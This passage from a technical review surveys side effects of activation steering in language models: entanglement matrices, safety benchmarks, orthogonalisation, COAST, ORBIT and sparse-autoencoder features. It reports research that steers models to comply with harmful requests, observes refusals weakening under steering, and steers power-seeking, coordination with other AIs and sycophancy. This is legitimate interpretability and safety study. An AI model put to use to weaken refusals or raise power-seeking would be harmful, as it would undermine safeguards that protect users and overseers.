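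The judge does not seem to have produced this pattern by confusing the behaviours, because the strongest pattern in its scores for unsteered answers explains only 9–10% of the variance. A preference for long answers does not seem to explain it either, since the main pattern's share rose slightly, to between 71% and 76%, when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. However, roughly half of the significant side effects stay largely the same when the pattern is removed.

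### Predicting side effects from the vectors

Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, 18–26% have effects with opposite signs. One such pair is thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty, from the first section. The elaboration pattern could explain this result. The thoroughness vector may make answers more elaborate, which leaves more room for caveats, while the vector for disclosing uncertainty may make answers terser and therefore less thorough. Ong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they confirmed nearly all of the opposite signs in separate significance tests.

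Cosine similarity cannot predict these pairs correctly, and neither can any other symmetric measure. If $f(v_i, v_j) = f(v_j, v_i)$, the measure gives one prediction $q$ for both effects. Suppose the true effects are $+a$ and $-b$, with $a$ and $b$ positive. Whatever the sign of $q$, it is wrong for one of them. The total squared error is

$$(a-q)^2 + (-b-q)^2$$

which is smallest at $q = (a-b)/2$, where it still equals $(a+b)^2/2$. For effects of +0.3 and −0.2, the best prediction is 0.05, which is off by 0.25 in both directions.

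This asymmetry is only part of the reason cosine similarity predicts side effects badly. The best symmetric prediction for any pair is the average of its two effects, and these averages account for about 60–65% of the total squared size of the effects in the matrix. (That figure is somewhat higher because it includes each vector's effect on its own behaviour.) Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 6% of the variance in held-out side effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. The best variant reached the 23% mentioned earlier, but which variant was best depended on the model, and an engineer would have to measure the side effects first to find out.

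Several studies cited by Ong and colleagues found that steering towards harmless goals can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Some researchers use the cosine between a new vector and the refusal vector as a safety check. But in all three models, this cosine had no positive correlation with the measured change in refusal, so a low value does not show that a vector is safe.

The forecast from the previous section avoids the symmetry problem because it represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector and the affected behaviour by a probe. The researchers tested it by checking the signs of the 10% of side effects it predicted to be strongest. It predicted the correct sign for 68% of these on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common sign was right for 50–58%.

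The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is less clear. Cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% on the same test, and the differences are within the margin of error. The forecast's main advantage over cosine similarity is that it also covers behaviours without a working steering vector. For side effects that were among the largest tenth, the forecast got the sign right at least 90% of the time, but its strongest predictions included only about a fifth of those effects.

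The size of a side effect depends more on the affected behaviour than on the steered one. The affected behaviour alone explains 34–49% of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour alone explains 5–15%. Some behaviours move easily under almost any vector, so a list of the behaviours that moved most under other vectors predicted the largest side effects better than the forecast did. About half of the top five behaviours on that list were among the most affected, compared with 25–34% of the forecast's top five. Compiling the list requires measurements from other steering vectors on the same model.

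### Side effects on safety benchmarks

The matrix depends on one judge's ratings of free text. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) instead measures side effects with 18 existing datasets, many of which have fixed correct answers. The datasets cover areas such as hallucination, bias, reasoning, social behaviour, and moral and political judgement. The paper compares five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three add a vector to the residual stream, and the other two remove or reset the state's component along a direction.

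They define the entanglement score as the root mean square change on all datasets outside the area that the steering targets:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $O$ is the set of those datasets and $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1. Because the changes are squared, an improvement raises entanglement as much as a loss of the same size. A large change on one dataset can also give the same entanglement as small changes on all of them. With ten datasets, a change of 30 percentage points on one and none on the others gives an entanglement of 0.095, and so does a change of 9.5 points on all ten.

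Siu and colleagues measure the intended effect as the gain divided by the room left for improvement. If a model's score on a bias test rises from 0.90 to 0.92, it has closed a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 20%. They do not scale the side effects in this way, so comparing effectiveness with side effects favours steering.

Steering against hallucination often changed other areas more than its target. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was above 1 in only two of the 15 combinations of method and model, and it was negative in four because hallucination got worse. The clearest success was on Llama 3.1 8B, where two methods improved accuracy on questions about Wikipedia facts by roughly 50%. On Gemma and Qwen, hardly any steering worked on those questions.

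Steering against bias had a ratio above 1 in 13 of the 15 combinations, but its effectiveness stayed below 20%. The models already scored well on bias, so the gains were a few points at most. On Gemma and Qwen, bias steering also changed hallucination rates in ways the researchers could not predict.

The political side effects went in both directions. In the political test, a model is asked to agree with a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion, and the score is how often it chooses the left-leaning one. Compared with each model's unsteered answers, steering against hallucination shifted this share by up to 25% towards the right and up to 28% towards the left. Steering against contradictions of a text in the prompt, for example, moved Gemma left and Llama right. Someone who tests such an intervention on one model therefore can't assume that another model will shift in the same direction.

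Two vectors for the same target can also have opposite side effects in the same model. Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B away from unsupported factual claims with a CAA vector and with a vector from principal component analysis (PCA). The PCA vector also reduced contradictions of the prompt, while the CAA vector increased them. So at least some side effects depend on how researchers estimate or apply the vector, and a different method might avoid them.

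Steering hardly changed reasoning, where entanglement stayed below 2% in every case. Entanglement for social behaviour and for moral and political judgement exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models. The social tests cover flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. The reasoning result comes mainly from multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens, so it does not show that a steered model can still work through a long problem, where an early error can affect every later step.

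### Evidence for smaller side effects

In some experiments, steering mostly changed the intended concept. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for ten personality traits, two for each of the Big Five dimensions. They picked two traits, nervous and careless, whose vectors overlap with a cosine of 0.60. Adding the nervous vector at strength 2 raised the judged nervousness of the answers from 13.0 to 96.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, and raised carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. The side effect was 15.4 points, or 18% of the intended effect of 83.8 points.

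The cosine between the nervous and careless vectors was also a poor guide to the side effect. Adding the nervous vector at strength 2 raised carelessness by only 15 points, while adding the careless vector at strength 1 raised it by 81. If the two vectors are about equally long, the nervous vector at strength 2 moves the state 1.2 times as far along the careless direction as the careless vector at strength 1, so the overlap would suggest a larger increase.

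In another test, Feng and colleagues held the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varied the compassionate vector. Each unit of the compassionate vector changed agreeableness by 5.3 points on average, almost nine times as much as it changed extraversion (0.6 points). When they combined vectors, the side effects added up. The inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the nervous vector alone raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4.

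These results conflict with the large matrix less than they seem to. A side effect of 15.4 points is 15% of the personality scale. As a share of the scale, that is about twice the median significant side effect that Ong and colleagues found. It looks small because the intended effect was very large. The comparison is rough because different judges scored the two scales. The personality tests also cover only a few of the 45 possible pairs of ten vectors.

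In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) found no side effect between some pairs of behaviours until they trained the model to connect them. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours. One, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. Another, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. For each character, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about it, mixed with ordinary web text. They did not tell the model to behave like the character, and after training it still showed neither behaviour on its own.

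The researchers then computed a steering vector for one behaviour, such as a preference for owls, and tested whether steering with it also produced the other. Before the model was trained on the documents, steering did not produce the second behaviour at any layer or strength. After training, the second behaviour appeared in up to 60% of answers for Acaciawl, 70% for Ducky and 90% for the third character, an alien who studies quantum physics to conquer humanity.

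Overlap between the vectors does not explain this effect. When Hahm and colleagues removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector, that behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 60% and 80% of answers. This fits the previous section's point that later layers can turn one concept into another even when their vectors are at right angles.

Each percentage comes from only ten answers and is the highest over many layers and strengths, so the exact values are unreliable. The contrast with the untrained model is much stronger evidence, because the same kind of search found no side effects there. But that result covers behaviours with no obvious connection, and the test counted only answers that clearly showed the second behaviour, so it would have missed a shift of 0.2 points on a four-point scale. The experiment shows that steering does not automatically disturb every other behaviour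 and that training can create a side effect. Ordinary training data may create many such links, since traits like calmness and reliability often occur together in text, but Hahm and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Steering strength, judges and model size

All these figures depend on how strongly the researchers steered. Ong and colleagues used the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate, so their figures describe steering near its usable limit. Since the scores changed almost linearly with strength, halving the range would roughly halve both the side effects and the intended effect. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this rule, steering against hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

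Beyond a certain strength, steering harder often weakens the target behaviour while further degrading the answers. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Most behaviours became more pronounced at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. The answers kept getting less coherent and less relevant to the question as strength increased. A study that averages over all strengths will therefore report larger losses in coherence and relevance than one that stops at the peak.

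Relative to the typical length of the residual stream, the highest steering strengths Ong and colleagues used were 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.1 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. By the formula in the previous section, adding a vector of that strength at right angles to the state would make normalisation shrink everything else by about 0.2%, 0.5% and 22% respectively. Shrinkage may therefore matter on Qwen, but it is far too small to explain the side effects on the Gemma models. Side effects were nonetheless about as common on Gemma-3-12B as on Qwen.

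Small effects are harder to interpret when a judge model scores the answers. The judge in the large matrix assigns a probability to each of the four ratings, and the score is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities. Moving 20% of the probability from a rating of 2 to a rating of 3 raises the score by 0.2, about the size of the median side effect. A reader might not notice such a change in a single answer.

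A second judge from a different model family ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the team's pass mark of 0.70. The judge in *PERSONA* agreed more closely with humans, with an average correlation of 0.91 with three experts across 200 answers. Siu and colleagues' results on political views and reasoning do not depend on a judge model.

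The two broad measurements cover only models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, and they show no clear trend with size. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the large matrix, significant side effects were more common on Gemma-3-12B than on Gemma-3-4B, although the smallest detectable effect was about the same for both.

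## Correcting the steering vector without leaving the residual stream

If overlapping directions cause most side effects, a simple remedy is to remove the overlap from the steering vector before adding it. The side effect should then disappear, and the intended effect should shrink by an amount that depends only on the angle between the two directions. Several groups have tried this, and their results also show how much of the entanglement comes from overlap.

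### Projecting out a protected concept

Let $v$ be the steering vector and $u_2$ a vector of length one for a concept that should stay the same. Orthogonalisation subtracts from $v$ its component along $u_2$:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v\cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

Since $v^{\perp}\cdot u_2 = 0$, adding any multiple of $v^{\perp}$ leaves the readout of the protected concept unchanged.

Take two dimensions, with $u_1 = (1, 0)$ for the target and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for the protected concept, so that their cosine is 0.6. Steering along $u_1$ with strength 5 raises the target's readout by 5 and the other by 3. The projection gives

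$$u_1 - 0.6\,u_2 = (0.64,\,-0.48)$$

Adding this vector with strength 5 raises the target by 3.2, which is 36% less than the original vector did, and leaves the other readout unchanged. To restore the full effect, the engineer must raise the strength to 7.8, which moves the state by $(5, -3.75)$, a shift 25% longer than the original.

In general, projection keeps a share $1-\cos^2\theta$ of the intended effect, and the shift that restores the full effect is $1/\sin\theta$ times as long as the original:

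| Cosine between the two directions | Intended effect left at the same strength | Relative length of the shift that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.25 |
| 0.87 | 24% | 2.03 |

A longer shift also moves other concepts further and makes normalisation shrink the rest of the state more, but these effects are small when the overlap is moderate. If removing an overlap of 0.4 makes steering much weaker, geometry alone doesn't explain the loss.

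To protect several concepts, an engineer has to project the whole space spanned by their directions out of the steering vector. Subtracting the directions one at a time doesn't work if they overlap, because removing the second can put back some of the first.

### Personality traits

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a mean-difference vector for each Big Five trait from texts labelled high or low on that trait. The vectors for openness and extraversion had a cosine of 0.68, while those for conscientiousness and extraversion were almost at right angles (0.04). The neuroticism vector pointed partly away from all the others, with cosines from −0.41 to −0.55.

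Making all five vectors orthogonal reduced the overlap but also made steering substantially weaker. The loss of length does not obviously explain this, since the published cosines imply that the openness vector keeps about 65% of its length after projection away from the other four. Bhandari and colleagues also tried separating only agreeableness and openness, whose cosine is 0.37, and again report a significant drop in steering strength, even though that projection leaves 93% of the length.

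Their explanation is that the traits share meaning the model needs for coherent text. Without the shared part, the vector points away from the activations the model normally produces and responds to. They therefore orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They don't report how large the drops were, so the geometric loss may account for more of them than the wording suggests.

### Setting a concept instead of pushing it

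Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, deal with overlap in a different way. They write the state as

$$h = r + z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2$$

where $r$ is at right angles to both steering vectors. They then replace $z_1$ and $z_2$ with target values, such as the typical level in texts that show the behaviour. Despite the word "orthogonal" in the title, the steering vectors themselves stay the same: raising $z_1$ by 2 adds $2u_1$ to the state, as ordinary steering would. The difference is that the method computes how far each state still has to move, and it allows for the overlap when it sets two concepts at once.

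The main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat and behaviours such as power-seeking and coordination with other AIs, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87. To measure interference, Ogasawara and colleagues steered one behaviour at a fixed strength, varied the strength of a second vector and took the standard deviation of the first behaviour's score. For strongly overlapping pairs, the standard deviation averaged 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 with their method.

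Most of that gain seems to come from setting each concept to a chosen level rather than from handling the overlap. A simpler version sets the two concepts one after the other and ignores the overlap. Its interference was 0.98 for the concept set first and 0.36 for the one set last, an average of 0.67, which is lower than with the full method. Allowing for the overlap makes the order irrelevant, but here it didn't reduce average interference further. The method also helped where there was almost no overlap to correct. The wealth-seeking and myopia vectors have a cosine of 0.03, yet the method reduced how much varying the myopia vector disturbed wealth-seeking from 0.57 to 0.22.

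The same paper gives the example of a model that acts as a therapist, which should be warm but not sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85% to 46%, but warmth also fell, from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector in the ordinary way raised warmth to only 30%. Setting both concepts raised it to 43%, which is still less than half of the way back. Both methods raised sycophancy slightly, to 51.5%. Confounded training examples may again be part of the reason, since hardly any were warm without also being sycophantic, and a change of coordinates can't make up for that lack.

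### Sycophancy and justified changes of mind

A model could avoid sycophancy by never changing its answer, but then it would never correct its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given a note with supporting evidence. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones under these conditions, averaged over four datasets.

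Reducing one kind of change often reduced the other, even without steering. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, it yielded 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also corrected itself 53.7 points less often when the evidence came as a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when it came as the user's own claim. The trade-off therefore can't come only from how steering vectors are computed or added.

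For steering, they computed one vector for yielding and one for justified updating. The cosine similarity between the two was positive in every model and dataset, ranging from 0.40 to 0.84. They then removed from each vector its component along the other and compared the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The 36 settings they tested differed in the model, the intervention site and the behaviour steered. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not increase and correction improved with both forms of evidence.

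Orthogonalising raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10, but 26 still failed. The criterion for selectivity has no minimum effect size, so an improvement of 1.3 points is enough to pass. The gains also depended on the model, with the count rising from 0 to 3 on Llama 3.2 3B but falling from 2 to 1 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, steering attention heads with vectors that had not been orthogonalised gave the best result. Yielding fell by 10.3 points, and correction rose by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

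The cosines may be high partly because of how the researchers built the vectors. Each vector is the difference between the activations for a conversation with a second user message and those for the same conversation without one. Both vectors therefore include whatever any second message would add, such as the information that the user has replied. Subtracting the activations for a conversation with a neutral second message instead would better estimate how closely the two behaviours are linked.

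Removing overlap has reduced side effects less than we would expect if overlap were their main cause. Projection also failed to stop the linked behaviour from appearing in Hahm and colleagues' invented characters. Overlap probably matters for closely related concepts, but confounded examples and later computation can still cause side effects after it is removed.

### Weighing all directions at once

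Projection protects one concept completely and ignores all the others. Nguyen and colleagues instead give every direction a cost and look for the cheapest shift that still steers. The cost is their measure of collateral damage, the average squared change in the readouts of non-target features. Let $u$ be the target direction and $c$ the cosine that the steered state $x$ should have with it. After scaling $h$ and $u$ to length one, their method, called COAST, solves

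$$\min_x\; (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x\rVert = 1,\;\; u\cdot x = c$$

and then restores the original length of the state.

The matrix $\Sigma$ should describe all the model's features, but nobody has a complete list of them, so Nguyen and colleagues use the average of $hh^\top$ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. An activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, so this average puts a larger penalty on changes along directions that the model uses often or strongly.

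In three dimensions, the possible states form a globe with $u$ at the north pole, and the condition $u\cdot x = c$ selects a circle of latitude. If every direction costs the same, the best point is the nearest one on that circle, straight along the meridian:

$$x^{*} = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\frac{h-(u\cdot h)\,u}{\lVert h-(u\cdot h)\,u\rVert}$$

This is spherical interpolation, an established way of rotating one vector towards another. If the costs differ, a lower-cost point may lie elsewhere on the circle. No closed formula gives that point, so COAST starts at $x^{*}$ and moves along the circle by gradient descent.

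Without the condition on length, the problem does have a closed form. The cheapest shift that raises the target's readout by $t$ is

$$\delta = t\,\frac{\Sigma^{-1}u}{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}$$

This has the same form as the steering vector of Park and colleagues, with $\Sigma$ in place of their covariance. Orthogonalisation is a limiting case. If movement along $u_2$ is penalised heavily and all other movement hardly at all, $\delta$ points along the projected vector from the worked example.

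The evidence that this weighting helps is weak. Collateral damage correlated strongly with lower accuracy on six benchmarks, but the measurements came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so even a measure that ignored direction might have correlated well.

Comparing COAST with spherical interpolation is a better test, because only COAST accounts for the different side effects. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods differed by at most 2.1 percentage points in success rate and 0.3 in accuracy. COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than plain addition at the same success rate. But since spherical interpolation did nearly as well, most of that advantage probably comes from what the two methods share, such as keeping the length constant and adapting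 the shift to each token.

However, the experiments used only a single gradient step from the starting point, so the full minimum could still be better.

### Rotation, sequential training and cleaner extraction

Ordinary steering with several traits adds their vectors, which can cancel out or reinforce each other. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, replace the sum with one rotation. They find the space spanned by the chosen traits' directions and split the state into a part inside it, $h_{\text{in}}$, and a part outside it, $h_{\text{out}}$. Then they turn only the inside part:

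$$h' = h_{\text{out}} + \lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\,t$$

The unit vector $t$ combines the traits that the current token opposes, with more weight on those it opposes more strongly. If it opposes none of them, the state does not change. An optional step adds a small push within the same space. Like COAST, ORBIT changes the normalised copies of the residual stream that attention and MLPs read, rather than the stream itself.

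Ghasemi and colleagues tested one to three traits at a time in three models, on two benchmarks. Their main measure is positive only if every chosen trait improves. It was positive for ORBIT in all 18 combinations, though only 0.02 in one of them, and negative in three when the vectors were added. Accuracy on six small benchmarks mostly stayed within 3 percentage points of the unsteered model's. These results show better control of the chosen traits, but they provide little evidence about overlap as a cause, because ORBIT also steers at every layer and skips tokens that already fit.

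Once one steering vector has changed the model's activations, the next acts on activations unlike those used to estimate it. To address this, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) train the vectors sequentially in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. Each vector is the weight vector of a classifier trained to recognise its trait both in ordinary activations and in activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts.

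On Llama 3 8B, these vectors gave higher trait scores than independently trained ones at the same perplexity. Hoppe and colleagues describe the vectors as effectively orthogonal, but the training only makes each classifier work despite the earlier shifts and doesn't force the vectors to be at right angles. The answers were at most 20 tokens long, so side effects had few tokens over which to build up.

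Another option is to start with a better vector. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compare prompts with and without a prefix, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Most methods read the activation at a fixed token near the end of the prompt. When Davarmanesh et al. tried four closing tokens, the share of fears in their benchmark that they could steer Llama 3.1 8B towards ranged from 9% to 75%, depending on the token.

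At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token that attends most to the prefix. This raised the share of 512 concepts they could steer from 49.3% to 78.2%. Using the amount of attention as a graded training label and choosing layers in a similar way raised it to about 95%. These figures only measure success on the target concept. A cleaner vector might also have fewer side effects or allow a lower steering strength, but showing this would require measuring other behaviours.

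### Knowing what to protect

The methods differ in how much an engineer has to know beforehand:

| Method | What it needs to know about the concepts to be protected |
|---|---|
| Orthogonalisation | A direction for each one, and so examples with and without it |
| Setting concept levels (Ogasawara and colleagues) | A direction for each one and its typical levels with and without the behaviour |
| COAST (Nguyen and colleagues) | No list of concepts, but a text sample in which they occur often enough to count |
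| ORBIT (Ghasemi and colleagues) | Contrasting examples for every trait in the chosen set; it has no specific protection for other concepts |
| Sequential training (Hoppe and colleagues) | Labelled examples for every steered trait and a fixed training order; nothing about other concepts |
| Attention-guided extraction (Davarmanesh and colleagues) | Nothing; it uses only prompts with and without the target concept |

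Most of these methods can protect only what someone has thought to list. A typical vector in Ong and colleagues' matrix had more than twenty side effects, which would be hard to name in full beforehand. COAST needs no list, but what it protects depends on the text sample. For example, a sample of ordinary web pages probably gives refusal little weight, because such pages contain few refusals of harmful requests.

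If an engineer can protect only one direction, the contrast between elaborate and terse answers may be a good choice, since it was the main pattern in that matrix.

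## Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Most of the corrections in the previous section require a list of concepts to protect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might provide one, because it learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without labelled examples. Many of these directions seem to match one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers hoped that steering with one of them would change only that concept.

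### Training an SAE

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ of length $d$ into $m$ feature values $a_k$, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$a = \sigma(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k w_k$$

The function $\sigma$ helps make most feature values zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU also sets positive values below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. The vector $w_k$ is the decoder direction of feature $k$, which one unit of that feature adds to the rebuilt activation.

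Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |a_k|\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows with the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature values to zero. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Decoder directions normally have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the feature values smaller and the directions longer to compensate.

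Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where each activation is a vector of 2,304 numbers. The SAEs had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active per token. Neither term of the loss measures whether a feature matches a human concept or what steering with it does. After training, another language model typically labels each feature by describing the texts on which it is active.

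### Two ways to steer with a feature

The simplest way is to use the decoder direction as a steering vector and add $\alpha w_k$ to the residual stream. The other way, known as clamping, is to run the encoder, set the value of feature $k$ to a chosen number $c$, and decode. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also add back the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. All the other features then cancel out:

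$$h' = \hat h + (c - a_k)\,w_k + e = h + (c - a_k)\,w_k$$

So clamping also adds a multiple of the decoder direction, but the amount depends on the token. If the feature has a value of 30 at one token and 0 at the next, clamping it to 100 adds 70 units at the first token and 100 at the second. Clamping it to zero removes 30 units at the first and doesn't change the second, whereas subtracting a fixed vector would change both. This makes clamping attractive for suppressing a concept.

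Some versions, including the formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), leave out the error $e$. Every token then loses it, even where the clamp would not have changed the feature. This loss can be large. One SAE from Korznikov and colleagues, with 160 active features, explained 85% of the variance in the activations, so its typical error was about 39% as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average activation ($\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$).

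With either method, the residual stream receives a dense vector. "Sparse" means that few features are active at each token, but a single feature's decoder direction generally has non-zero entries in all $d$ coordinates, and every later head and MLP can read them. Overlap, normalisation and later computation can therefore cause side effects, as with any other steering vector. An SAE doesn't need contrasting examples, so it avoids their confounds, but its training can still combine several concepts in one feature for other reasons.

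### Reconstruction error, splitting and absorption

An SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding the directions that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features each. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

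A rare concept may therefore have no feature of its own. Its content may end up in the reconstruction error, where no feature can steer it, or in features for other concepts. The artificial data may exaggerate the problem, since 20 active directions in 100 dimensions are more crowded than 320 in 2,304. But the directions occurred independently, which makes them easier to tell apart than real concepts.

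Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary divides one concept into several narrower features. Instead of one feature for baseball, a dictionary might contain separate ones for players, leagues and scores. Steering with one of them gives a narrow version of the concept, and clamping one to zero leaves the others active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of picking the features whose values correlate best with a behaviour. The paper found that this does not reliably pick the best features for steering, and that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a classifier for the behaviour steer about equally well. It therefore recommends including split features.

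Feature absorption happens when a specific feature takes over part of a general one, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Let $p$ be a direction for "this word begins with L" and $q$ a direction for "lion", both of length one and at right angles. The word "lion" then has the activation $p + q$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two values of 1, which costs $2\lambda$. If its lion feature instead points along

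$$w_{\text{lion}} = \frac{p+q}{\sqrt 2}$$

a single value of $\sqrt 2$ is enough, and the cost falls to $1.41\lambda$. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the cheaper one, in which the general feature for L is inactive on "lion".

Steering with this lion feature at strength 5 adds 3.5 units of "lion" and 3.5 units of "begins with L", although the two directions are at right angles. Clamping the general feature to zero doesn't remove the letter information from "lion", because the feature is already zero there. Absorption can also be partial, so that the general feature stays active but has a lower value when the specific one is active. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a measure for these cases.

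### Off-target effects of single features

An early quantitative test showed that a feature's label does not reliably predict what steering with it does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views. To find a usable range of strengths, the researchers first measured accuracy on general knowledge questions. For all 29 features, it held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range.

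Within the usable range, many features had the expected effect. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Similarly, a feature active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%.

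The researchers chose the features by the texts that activated them, and amplifying a feature that is active on discussions of bias need not reduce or increase bias. The model's associations may also contribute to the side effects, since political views occur together in its training text. In a limited comparison, Anthropic found that prompts had side effects on these political questions comparable to those of features. If the model's associations do contribute, a better dictionary alone would not remove the side effects.

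A broad effect can also be useful. Steering with a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" at strength 5 lowered the age bias score by 17%, the disability bias score by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. However, the experiment covered only 29 of millions of features, and the researchers estimated each answer probability from only ten samples, so small differences are unreliable.

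Feature steering can also damage abilities that have little to do with its target. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered features to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. The model also refused harmless requests more often, and its scores fell on two tests, one of factual recall and one of reasoning. It never refused a question in either test, so refusals did not cause the lower scores.

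Newer measurements show that side effects vary between features and are partly predictable. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Duan measured the side effect as the number of features in a later layer that changed by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the next-token scores.

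To a first approximation, the change in a later feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(h)\cdot w_k$$

where $\phi_j(h)$ is the value of that feature as a function of the steered state $h$. A direction that lies close to many others should therefore move more later features. This was the best single predictor of side effects on GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.47. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best was how strongly the direction acts on the output scores (0.46).

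Duan then combined such predictors to select features in advance and tested them on new passages. On Llama, the features with the best predicted scores had 26% smaller side effects than those with the worst (0.209 against 0.281), for the same size of effect on the output. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference was only 4%. Selecting features this way reduces the changes in later features but doesn't eliminate them, and Duan did not test whether the model's behaviour also changed less.

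The same study measured how consistent a feature's effect is across passages. For each passage, it computed the absolute cosine similarity between the change in next-token scores and the feature's average change. The average was 0.80–0.88 on Pythia-70M and 0.54–0.61 on GPT-2 small, but only about 0.2 on Gemma and Llama. So even at a fixed strength, the same feature shifted the larger models' predictions in very different directions depending on the text. The SAEs also differed between the models, so model size may not be the reason.

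### AxBench and the choice of feature

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compares SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler vectors. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the method steers it towards a concept, such as baseball. A judge model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

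$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

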